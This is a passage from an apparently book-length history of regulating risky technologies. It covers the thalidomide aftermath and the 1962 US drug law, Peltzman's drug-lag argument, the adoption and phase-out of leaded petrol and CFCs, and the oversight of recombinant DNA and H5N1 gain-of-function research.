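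German prosecutors charged several of Grünenthal's managers and scientists, and their trial opened in May 1968. In 1970 the company agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks, and that December the court ended the trial without a verdict. Parliament set up a foundation to pay pensions, added public money and barred further claims against Grünenthal. The company's contribution ran out in 1997, and taxpayers have paid for most of the pensions since. In Britain, Distillers reached a general settlement in 1973 after a newspaper campaign, and the trust it funded still supports survivors. They are now in their sixties, and many need more help as they age because the ways they have used their bodies all their lives wear out the joints.

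### How the 1962 law changed the gate

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on companies that sold new drugs of doubtful value at high prices. His proposals met strong opposition until July 1962, when the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's role in keeping thalidomide off the market. In October Congress passed the Drug Amendments of 1962, usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The table combines the amendments with the 1963 regulations on drug testing.

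| | 1938 law | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | The drug can go on sale after 60 days | The drug stays off the market |
| What the company must show | Safety | Safety, and effectiveness in well-controlled studies |
| Before tests on people | No report to the FDA | The company submits animal tests and a plan for the trials |
| Patients in trials | No rule on consent | Doctors must obtain consent, unless they judge it not feasible or against the patient's interests |
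| Drugs already on sale | Suspension after a hearing if the drug proves unsafe | Withdrawal also for lack of evidence that it works, and immediate suspension if the danger is imminent |

The change in the first row replaced default approval with default refusal. Officials still had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but a drug no longer went on sale if they missed the deadline. A forgetful or overworked reviewer can let a dangerous drug through under default approval, or keep a useful one from patients under default refusal. The change would have made little difference to thalidomide, since Kelsey and her colleagues met every deadline.

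The rule on effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide either, because the drug worked well as a sedative. The rules on testing dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in the United States. Companies now had to meet conditions before they first tested a drug on people, which Kelsey considered the greatest change, and they had to tell the FDA which doctors had the drug.

Congress also applied the effectiveness rule to most prescription drugs approved since 1938 and gave their makers at least two years to produce evidence. Removing the drugs that failed took far longer. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court was still deciding whether the rule covered citrus-skin extract pills that a company had sold since the 1950s. One expert panel had found no proof that the pills were effective for any medical use. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 older products ineffective.

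### The drug lag

The economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the amendments did more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. He concluded that patients lost far more by missing out on effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports that he put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

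To separate the law's effect from other causes, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It related the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He used it to estimate that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the amendments.

Peltzman based his forecast on only fifteen years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so his result depends on his equation correctly predicting that the number would have recovered without the law. He also compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Economists who later used Britain as a control found that drug research had become less productive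 in both countries, but more so in the United States. The amendments therefore probably caused a large part of the decline, but not all of it.

Putting a value on the missing drugs is harder. Peltzman judged a drug's worth mainly by what doctors and patients kept buying, and said that using expert evaluations instead did not change his conclusion. But buyers may not reliably notice when a drug doesn't work. The FDA's review of older drugs found hundreds of ineffective products that doctors and patients had used for years.

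Peltzman's article also leaves out the law's effect on safety, which he covered in a longer study, so it does not measure the full value of the amendments. Preventing even one disaster on the scale of thalidomide would be a very large benefit. Critics of the amendments can fairly answer that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 law, which had no rule on effectiveness. The thalidomide case is good evidence for reviewing safety before sale and for controlling samples, but it gives little support to the effectiveness requirement that Peltzman criticised.

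Critics called the growing gap between American and foreign approvals the "drug lag". They argued that reviewers have a reason to be too cautious, because a dangerous drug has visible victims, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it exists. The lag both hurt and helped Americans in the case of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA did not approve one for preventing deaths after a heart attack until 1981, years after some were in use in Europe. But it never approved practolol, a beta-blocker sold in Britain from 1970, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen.

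*Peltzman Revisited*, a recent working paper, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines still went through large controlled trials, so this is evidence for speeding up review in an emergency rather than removing it.

The FDA can also change its mind when a drug turns out to have a better use. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for a cancer of the bone marrow. Women taking it who could become pregnant had to have regular pregnancy tests and use contraception.

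## Leaded petrol and CFCs: one hazard warned of, one unforeseen

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped create leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. People used both products all over the world and then gave them up. Physicians had long known that lead was poisonous, and some objected to leaded petrol within three years of its going on sale. Nobody had a reason to fear CFCs until 1974, more than forty years after Midgley showed them to the public.

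Neither product fits Collingridge's dilemma of control neatly. Critics of leaded petrol knew of the danger while the product was still easy to replace, but the authorities allowed it anyway. Scientists discovered the danger of CFCs only after whole industries had come to rely on them, yet governments phased them out fairly quickly and at a bearable cost.

### The new petrol and its first victims

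Petrol engines of the early 1920s tended to knock, meaning that some of the fuel exploded before the flame from the spark plug reached it. Knock wasted power and could damage the engine. It also stopped designers from raising the compression (how much an engine squeezes its fuel and air before lighting them), which would have got more work out of the same fuel. On 9 December 1921, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021), researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried a fuel containing tetraethyl lead. The engine immediately ran more quietly and gave more power, and a few grams of the compound were enough to treat a gallon of fuel.

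Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General and head of the US Public Health Service, asked about the danger of leaded petrol in December 1922. Midgley replied that the company had given the matter serious thought but had no experimental data. He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. He had lead poisoning himself that winter. The fuel went on sale in February 1923 as Ethyl, a name that left out the word "lead".

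The first to die were workers who made the additive, a concentrated liquid that passes through the skin. In late October 1924, five men died at a Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey, some of them hallucinating and violent, and about 35 others fell ill. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts hundreds of poisoned refinery workers and at least 17 deaths. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. Midgley told reporters it was safe and washed his hands in the additive in front of them. In May 1925, the makers suspended sales while the government investigated.

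The deaths alarmed the public, but they were weak evidence that the fuel itself was dangerous. Workers handling the pure liquid took in far more lead than pedestrians breathing exhaust, and the companies could make their factories safer, as they later did. The deaths did not show whether small amounts of lead would harm millions of people over many years.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) takes its title from a remark by Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the additive. Geologists feared that American oil would soon run out, and Howard thought a substance that stretched the supply was too valuable to give up because of a suspected hazard.

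Alice Hamilton, a physician at Harvard, was the leading American expert on industrial poisoning. She said that no lead industry had ever eliminated poisoning, however strict its precautions. A factory could at least make rules for its own workers, but nobody could supervise every garage and street in the United States. She urged the companies to look for a different additive.

In a speech to safety engineers a month earlier, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied exhaust gases, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). Collingridge described the same problem 55 years later, except that Henderson already knew roughly what harm to expect.

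Henderson also thought doctors would be slow to notice the poisoning, because inhaled lead produces different symptoms from swallowed lead. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes his view that 999 ordinary physicians in a thousand would fail to recognise it as lead poisoning. An absence of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that the fuel was safe.

Cumming appointed a committee of seven experts to investigate. They examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, only some of whom worked with leaded petrol. The most exposed men had absorbed more lead, but the committee found no clear case of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations governed its manufacture and sale.

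The committee had taken about seven months, and few of the men it examined had worked with the fuel for long. Its members knew that chronic lead poisoning might take much longer to appear. They warned that wider experience could reveal harm and asked the government to continue the studies with money from Congress, but the government never did. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the industry paid for nearly all the research on the subject.

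The finding was a reasonable reading of the committee's evidence, but it was provisional and was wrongly treated as permanent. Sales had stopped for the inquiry, so the conference had some control over whether they resumed, but they resumed for good without anyone having to meet the condition attached. Cumming also had no legal power to ban the fuel, so even an unfavorable report might have led only to voluntary limits.

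Further studies might not have found the harm that later mattered most. Hamilton and Henderson were thinking mainly of adults with recognisable poisoning, and researchers could not easily measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s. But researchers in the 1920s had ample means to follow the garage workers for ten years, and doing so would have tested the claim that the body got rid of lead as fast as it took it in.

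### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, became the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He told the 1925 conference that the companies would give up tetraethyl lead if somebody proved it was an actual danger to the public, but that a possible danger was no reason to abandon a useful product. Historians call this the Kehoe rule or the Kehoe paradigm. It was the reverse of the 1938 drug law under which Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide, because it allowed leaded petrol to stay on sale for lack of evidence of harm.

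The rule is partly defensible, because critics can imagine a danger in almost any new product, and a government that banned everything on suspicion would lose a great deal. But it works only if somebody is looking for proof of harm. Kehoe ran the leading laboratory in the field with money from General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), the industry financed sympathetic scientists as guardians of the criteria for judging lead's effects on health. Critics, who usually had no data of their own, had to meet a standard of proof that their opponents set.

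Kehoe also argued on scientific grounds that lead was a natural part of the human body. He had found it in everyone he tested, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic. He believed that the body excreted the lead it absorbed, and that adults came to no harm below about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. However, the villagers used lead-glazed pottery, so they were a poor guide to what a body contains naturally.

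Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured traces of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, attacked this reasoning in 1965. He estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Kehoe had shown that the levels were typical, but typical levels could still be harmful if the whole population was contaminated.

### How cars came to need lead

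The industry had alternatives to lead in the 1920s. Midgley's own team had shown that ethanol, ordinary alcohol, also prevented knock, and Kovarik says executives falsely claimed that leaded petrol had no alternative. Alcohol had a real disadvantage, since a useful blend needed a tenth or more of it, whereas a few grams of lead had the same effect. It was also a common substance that no company could control by patent. Refusing lead in 1925 would have meant more expensive fuel or less efficient engines for some years. It might also have weakened Allied aircraft in the Second World War, which flew on high-octane leaded fuel. A government could have allowed lead in aircraft fuel and kept it out of cars.

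By Kovarik's figures, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. Carmakers built engines with steadily higher compression because they could count on fuel that resisted knock. Refiners could add lead to reach the required octane rating, which measures that resistance, so they had less need for costly equipment to make better petrol. Lead deposits also cushioned the exhaust valves, which let carmakers use softer metal. If a government had banned lead overnight in 1970, millions of cars would have run badly, and refineries could not have made enough suitable fuel.

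### Taking lead out

American carmakers moved away from leaded petrol because of smog rather than lead poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, planned to meet this requirement with catalytic converters, but lead ruins the catalyst inside them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made large petrol stations offer unleaded fuel from July 1974, and most new American cars needed it from the 1975 model year.

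On 23 February 1972, the EPA also proposed reducing lead in the remaining leaded fuel to protect people's health. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the agency read the law as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm, which amounted to dropping the Kehoe rule. Hanson, the official who wrote the proposal, struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly. Ethyl challenged the final rule in court and won before a three-judge panel in 1975. The full court reversed that decision the next year, five votes to four, and held that the EPA could act on a significant risk before anyone had proved harm.

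Nobody had run a careful experiment when companies began adding lead to petrol, but a national health survey happened to be under way as lead was being removed. It found that the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales. Industry scientists had argued that petrol contributed little to the lead in people's blood, and critics now had the evidence they had lacked.

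In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon, effective January 1986. Its analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), gave these estimates for 1986.

| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in middle-aged men | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Medical care and remedial teaching for children | 600 |
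| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining cost | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

Three quarters of the estimated benefits came from lower blood pressure, but the research on this was new and disputed, and the EPA did not base its decision on it. Without those benefits, the net benefit was still $1,316 million. Lead also fouled spark plugs and corroded exhausts, so drivers would save $1,101 million on maintenance and fuel. This was more than refiners would spend, so the rule could be supported even without counting health benefits. Most of the reduction in other pollutants would come from fewer drivers putting cheaper leaded petrol into cars with catalytic converters, which it ruined. The estimate for children included only the costs of treatment and teaching, not the earnings they might lose as adults.

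The $608 million covered only the last large step in phasing out leaded petrol. Most new cars had run on unleaded fuel since 1975, and by 1985 refiners had already bought much of the equipment they needed. The EPA also let refiners trade their lead allowances or save them for later, so the plants that could change most cheaply changed first. Earlier steps had cost more, though much of that spending went towards reducing smog.

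The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Other countries took longer, and Innospec, a maker of tetraethyl lead, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced in August 2021 that Algeria, the last country selling leaded petrol for cars, had stopped in July. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

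### Counting the lost IQ points

Lead affects the developing brain, and children with more of it in their blood score lower on intelligence tests on average. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, an average of 2.6 points each. They estimated the largest loss, about 5.9 points per person, for people born between 1966 and 1970.

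The researchers used national surveys that had measured young children's blood lead since 1976. For people born too early for those surveys, they estimated childhood blood lead from how much leaded petrol the country was using at the time. They multiplied each birth group's blood lead levels by the number of its members still alive in 2015, then used earlier studies of children's blood lead and IQ to estimate the effect on IQ.

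Petrol was not responsible for all 824 million points, because the surveys measured lead from every source, including paint, water pipes and food cans. The figures for older Americans are based on the assumption that blood lead tracked petrol sales before 1976 as it did afterwards. Studies of children also have to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty, since poor families more often live beside busy roads and in old houses. The estimate is too low as a measure of all the harm because it omits people who had died by 2015 and everyone outside the United States.

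Even if petrol accounted for only half the total, the harm would be far greater than the cost of stopping. Switching to another additive, as Hamilton asked, would have been inexpensive in 1925, and removing lead was still affordable sixty years later. The rule that critics must prove harm, and the lack of anyone independent to look for that proof, therefore explain most of the delay better than the cost of stopping does.

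### CFCs as a safety improvement

Household refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are all toxic, and leaks sometimes killed people. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Midgley to find a safer refrigerant. In 1928 his team settled on CFCs, which contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful of the gas before an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

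Unlike the hand-washing, this demonstration was fair, because CFCs were much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. A reviewer in 1930 who tested them for toxicity and flammability would have approved them, and refusing them would have led to more deaths.

The same stability that made CFCs safe also made them dangerous. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of one CFC in the air far out over the Atlantic, using a very sensitive detector he had invented in 1957. In 1973 he wrote that its presence was "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland, a chemist in California, wondered what eventually happened to these gases and investigated the question with Mario Molina.

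They published the answer as *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms (Cl) off them. Each atom can then destroy ozone (O₃), the form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen. The second frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule, and one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of them before something removes it. Molina and Rowland expected CFCs to stay in the atmosphere for between 40 and 150 years, so ozone levels would keep falling long after factories stopped making them.

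Chemists could hardly have foreseen the danger of CFCs in 1930, when they had only just begun to explain how ozone forms and could not have measured such small traces of the gases. After Lovelock built his detector, someone could have asked Rowland's question some years before Rowland did. A rule requiring makers of very stable chemicals to find out where those chemicals ended up might have prompted someone to ask it. But no such rule could have worked before about 1960, by which time CFCs were already in wide use.

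Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, severe ozone loss might have occurred before anyone understood it.

### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

The industry responded to Molina and Rowland much as Kehoe had responded to Hamilton and Henderson. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone. In the meantime it argued that the theory was unproven.

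American regulators banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all aerosol sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Aerosols accounted for about half of American CFC use. The ban inconvenienced hardly anyone, because many customers had already stopped buying aerosols and the replacement propellants, mostly hydrocarbons, were cheaper.

CFCs were harder to eliminate from refrigeration, foam-making and electronics than from aerosols. In 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering further rules, but it did not adopt them. The case for them also seemed to be weakening. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16.5 per cent, but by 1984 it had reduced this to between 2 and 4 per cent as chemists revised their measurements. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes. World use of CFCs, which had fallen as their use in aerosols declined,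 was growing again.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a large loss. Scientists later found that clouds in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere make chlorine much more destructive. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air where this happens.

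In the Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Most scientists suspected CFCs of causing the Antarctic ozone hole, but the results of the decisive research flights had not yet been released. The negotiators therefore acted on strong suspicion, as the American regulators had in 1978.

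DuPont began to change its position in September 1986, when it accepted the need for an international limit on CFCs. But in early March 1988 it still told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify a complete halt. Later that month a large scientific panel reported that ozone was falling over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

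That was in line with DuPont's old promise, but it also suited its interests. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict only them, whereas a treaty would bind their foreign rivals too. The scientific evidence probably determined when DuPont acted, and its commercial position made it easy to go so far. Ethyl, by contrast, had been founded to sell a single product.

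| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1923 | About 1930 |
| First serious warning of the danger | 1922 | 1974 |
| First lasting American restriction | 1973, upheld in 1976 | 1978 |
| End of use in American cars, or of most American production | 1996 | End of 1995 |
| End elsewhere | 2021 | 2010 deadline for developing countries |

### What the phase-out cost

Some people expected giving up CFCs to be ruinous. Shortly before American production ended, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, estimated in *The High Cost Of Cool* that the phase-out would cost between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

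The true total cost can't be looked up because it is spread over millions of decisions about equipment. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, used market prices instead. When a government limits the supply of a chemical, buyers bid up its price until enough of them switch to alternatives. The price increase therefore indicates the marginal cost, which is what it cost the last buyer who switched to do without another kilogram. Hammitt compared forecasts made just before and after the treaty with these later prices. The forecasts were generally too high, at least for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used compounds.

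The official estimates fell as well. In 1988 the EPA expected that halving CFC use over ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the target had become complete elimination by 1996, yet the expected cost had fallen to $2.45 per kilogram. Carmakers had forecast that new air conditioners would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but by 1997 the increase was between $40 and $400. The American Prospect cites past errors like these as evidence that industry wildly overestimates the cost of environmental rules.

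CFCs may be an unusually favourable example, however. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with results for 25 environmental and workplace rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for six. Some of the high forecasts were wrong because the rule cut pollution by less than planned, so the benefits may have fallen short too. The army's estimates for destroying chemical weapons, by contrast, were far too low.

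*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) cautions that a count like this also doesn't prove bias. Suppose nine rules in ten cost $1 billion and the tenth costs $11 billion, and nobody can tell in advance which rule will be the expensive one. The average cost is $2 billion, so that is the unbiased forecast for each rule, but it will be too high nine times out of ten.

### Why CFCs were easier to give up than expected

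Users found substitutes faster than anyone had forecast, partly because the treaty guaranteed a market for them. Chemical companies had little reason to invest in a more expensive refrigerant while CFCs remained legal. Once the limits were certain, the companies competed to replace CFCs. Many users needed no new chemical. Some electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs switched to water or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian telephone equipment maker, reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving $4 million.

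Owners of refrigerators and air conditioners did not have to scrap them either. The phase-out stopped production of new CFCs but let people keep using existing equipment and recycled gas, so most of the cost came when a machine was due for replacement anyway. Germany's first nuclear phase-out plan spared reactor owners in much the same way.

Five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States, and a few others supplied most of the rest of the world, so governments could limit production at a small number of factories instead of inspecting every user. Producers gained for a time, because the limits raised the price of what they could still sell. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, which captured part of that gain.

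The negotiators expected to learn more, so they made the treaty easy to tighten. If members cannot all agree, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for substances the treaty already covers, without asking every parliament to ratify a new text. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out brought little advantage. According to the World Meteorological Organization, countries have now phased out over 99 per cent of the production and consumption of the substances the treaty controls.

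The United States would have gained from phasing out CFCs even if it had acted alone, an assurance that a country giving up the hydrogen bomb alone did not have. Using the EPA's figures, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would have cost the same and brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. These figures cover several generations and depend on how one values deaths far in the future, but the estimated benefits far exceed the costs in both cases.

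CFC emissions are also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, where some foam makers were evidently using CFC-11 illegally, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable way to detect violations.

### Damage that outlasts the refusal

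Refusing CFCs late cost little money, but it could not remove the gases already in the air. Their chlorine, and bromine from related compounds, can stay there for decades to centuries, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). Old building insulation and landfills still release more of these gases. The level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen only about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole.

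The hole's size also depends on the weather. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex made it the largest in a decade and the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

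The latest full assessment by WMO and UNEP, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2025, American government scientists expected the Antarctic hole to recover around the late 2060s; a year later, they expected it to recover around the 2070s.

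Waiting longer to limit CFCs would have done far more damage. In 2009 Newman and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

The treaty's exemption for feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, is still causing damage. Negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used this way because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that both assumptions were wrong. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. At current rates the leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes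 by six to eleven years, with a central estimate of seven years, which would put recovery at about 2073. That implies an original date of about 2066, much later than WMO's 2040 for regions outside the poles, so the two estimates evidently measure recovery differently. The treaty's members could still limit the leaks or the use of feedstocks themselves.

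## Pathogen research: review at publication, at funding and before the work begins

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments because of a danger they could imagine but had never observed. Nobody could have done the same with CFCs in 1930, because chemists then had no way to imagine the danger.

Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and in 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines. Berg could not rule out harm, so he postponed the experiment.

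In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976 and made its grant holders follow them.

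### Why the 1974 pause cost so little

Few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments, and most of those depended on a few public funders, such as the NIH and Britain's Medical Research Council. Nobody had a product, a factory or a patient. Genentech, the first company set up to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976.

Scientists mainly risked losing the credit for being first, and nobody lost that if rivals stopped too. Szilard had asked physicists for a similar sacrifice in 1939, and his effort failed because one laboratory refused. Berg's group asked for less: that scientists put off a few experiments until a conference could discuss them. They also asked in peacetime, and several of them were giving up work they had planned to do themselves.

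The guidelines were strict at first. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take the work to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a laboratory secure enough. Genentech's scientists succeeded first by using a gene they had built from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover. The NIH began relaxing the rules that year. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions, because tests had shown that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and because nobody had become ill from years of the work.

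James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it. Most of the experiments that had worried the signers turned out to be safe, so the pause was largely a false refusal. But it lasted only seven months, and the NIH could loosen the rules as evidence came in. Berg doubted that anyone could repeat the pause in a commercial field. He wrote in 2008 that scientists should settle such questions while public institutions still do most of the research, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate.

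The guidelines specified how securely a laboratory had to contain an organism but, apart from prohibiting a few experiments, left scientists to decide whether to make it. They are still in force, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them after nearly fifty years. They apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The replacement would also cover natural microbes that cause disease in people, and toxins, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

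### Two finished manuscripts

By 2011 two teams had each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Madison, Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people, and the teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread that way. The NIH had paid for the work, and both laboratories had met the containment rules.

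Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. By then he had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The American government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work.

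The advice was hard to carry out because health officials and vaccine researchers had good reason to see the missing details, and nobody had set up a system for giving the details only to them. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The NSABB reviewed revised versions in late March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. By then, Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

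The experiments were finished by the time the board reviewed them, so it could influence only who read the methods. The viruses were already in freezers in two cities, and the risk of an accident had begun months before any adviser saw a manuscript. Fouchier had also told a conference that such a virus was possible, much as the Mike test had shown the Soviet Union that a hydrogen bomb would work. Refusing publication would have left most of the danger in place while keeping the results from people who might have used them to track or prevent a pandemic. Refusal at this stage offered less safety for the benefits lost than refusal at any other.

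The teams had set out to learn what would let the virus spread between mammals, so a grant reviewer could have asked, without unusual foresight, whether the answer was worth the risk. In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the biologist Gerald Fink had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special scrutiny, including those that would make a pathogen spread more easily. The government created the NSABB partly in response but did not require anyone to review such experiments before they began.

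In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a sixty-day pause in this kind of work, which they extended to a year. They resembled Berg's group in being a small community with shared funders, but differed in pausing after they had produced what people feared.

### Moving the decision to the funders

The American government then moved its review to an earlier stage. In March 2012 it told agencies to identify dangerous experiments on fifteen listed microbes and toxins in the research they funded. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, began reviewing proposals before funding any work to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Applicants had to show, among other things, that no safer method could answer the question. The department later extended the review to H7N9, another bird flu virus.

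In the summer of 2014, a run of accidents at federal laboratories made containment look less reliable. Staff at one may have been exposed to live anthrax, another had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In October the White House stopped new funding for *gain-of-function* research on influenza, SARS and MERS, here meaning experiments likely to make those viruses more dangerous or easier to spread through the air. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had since exempted ten of them.

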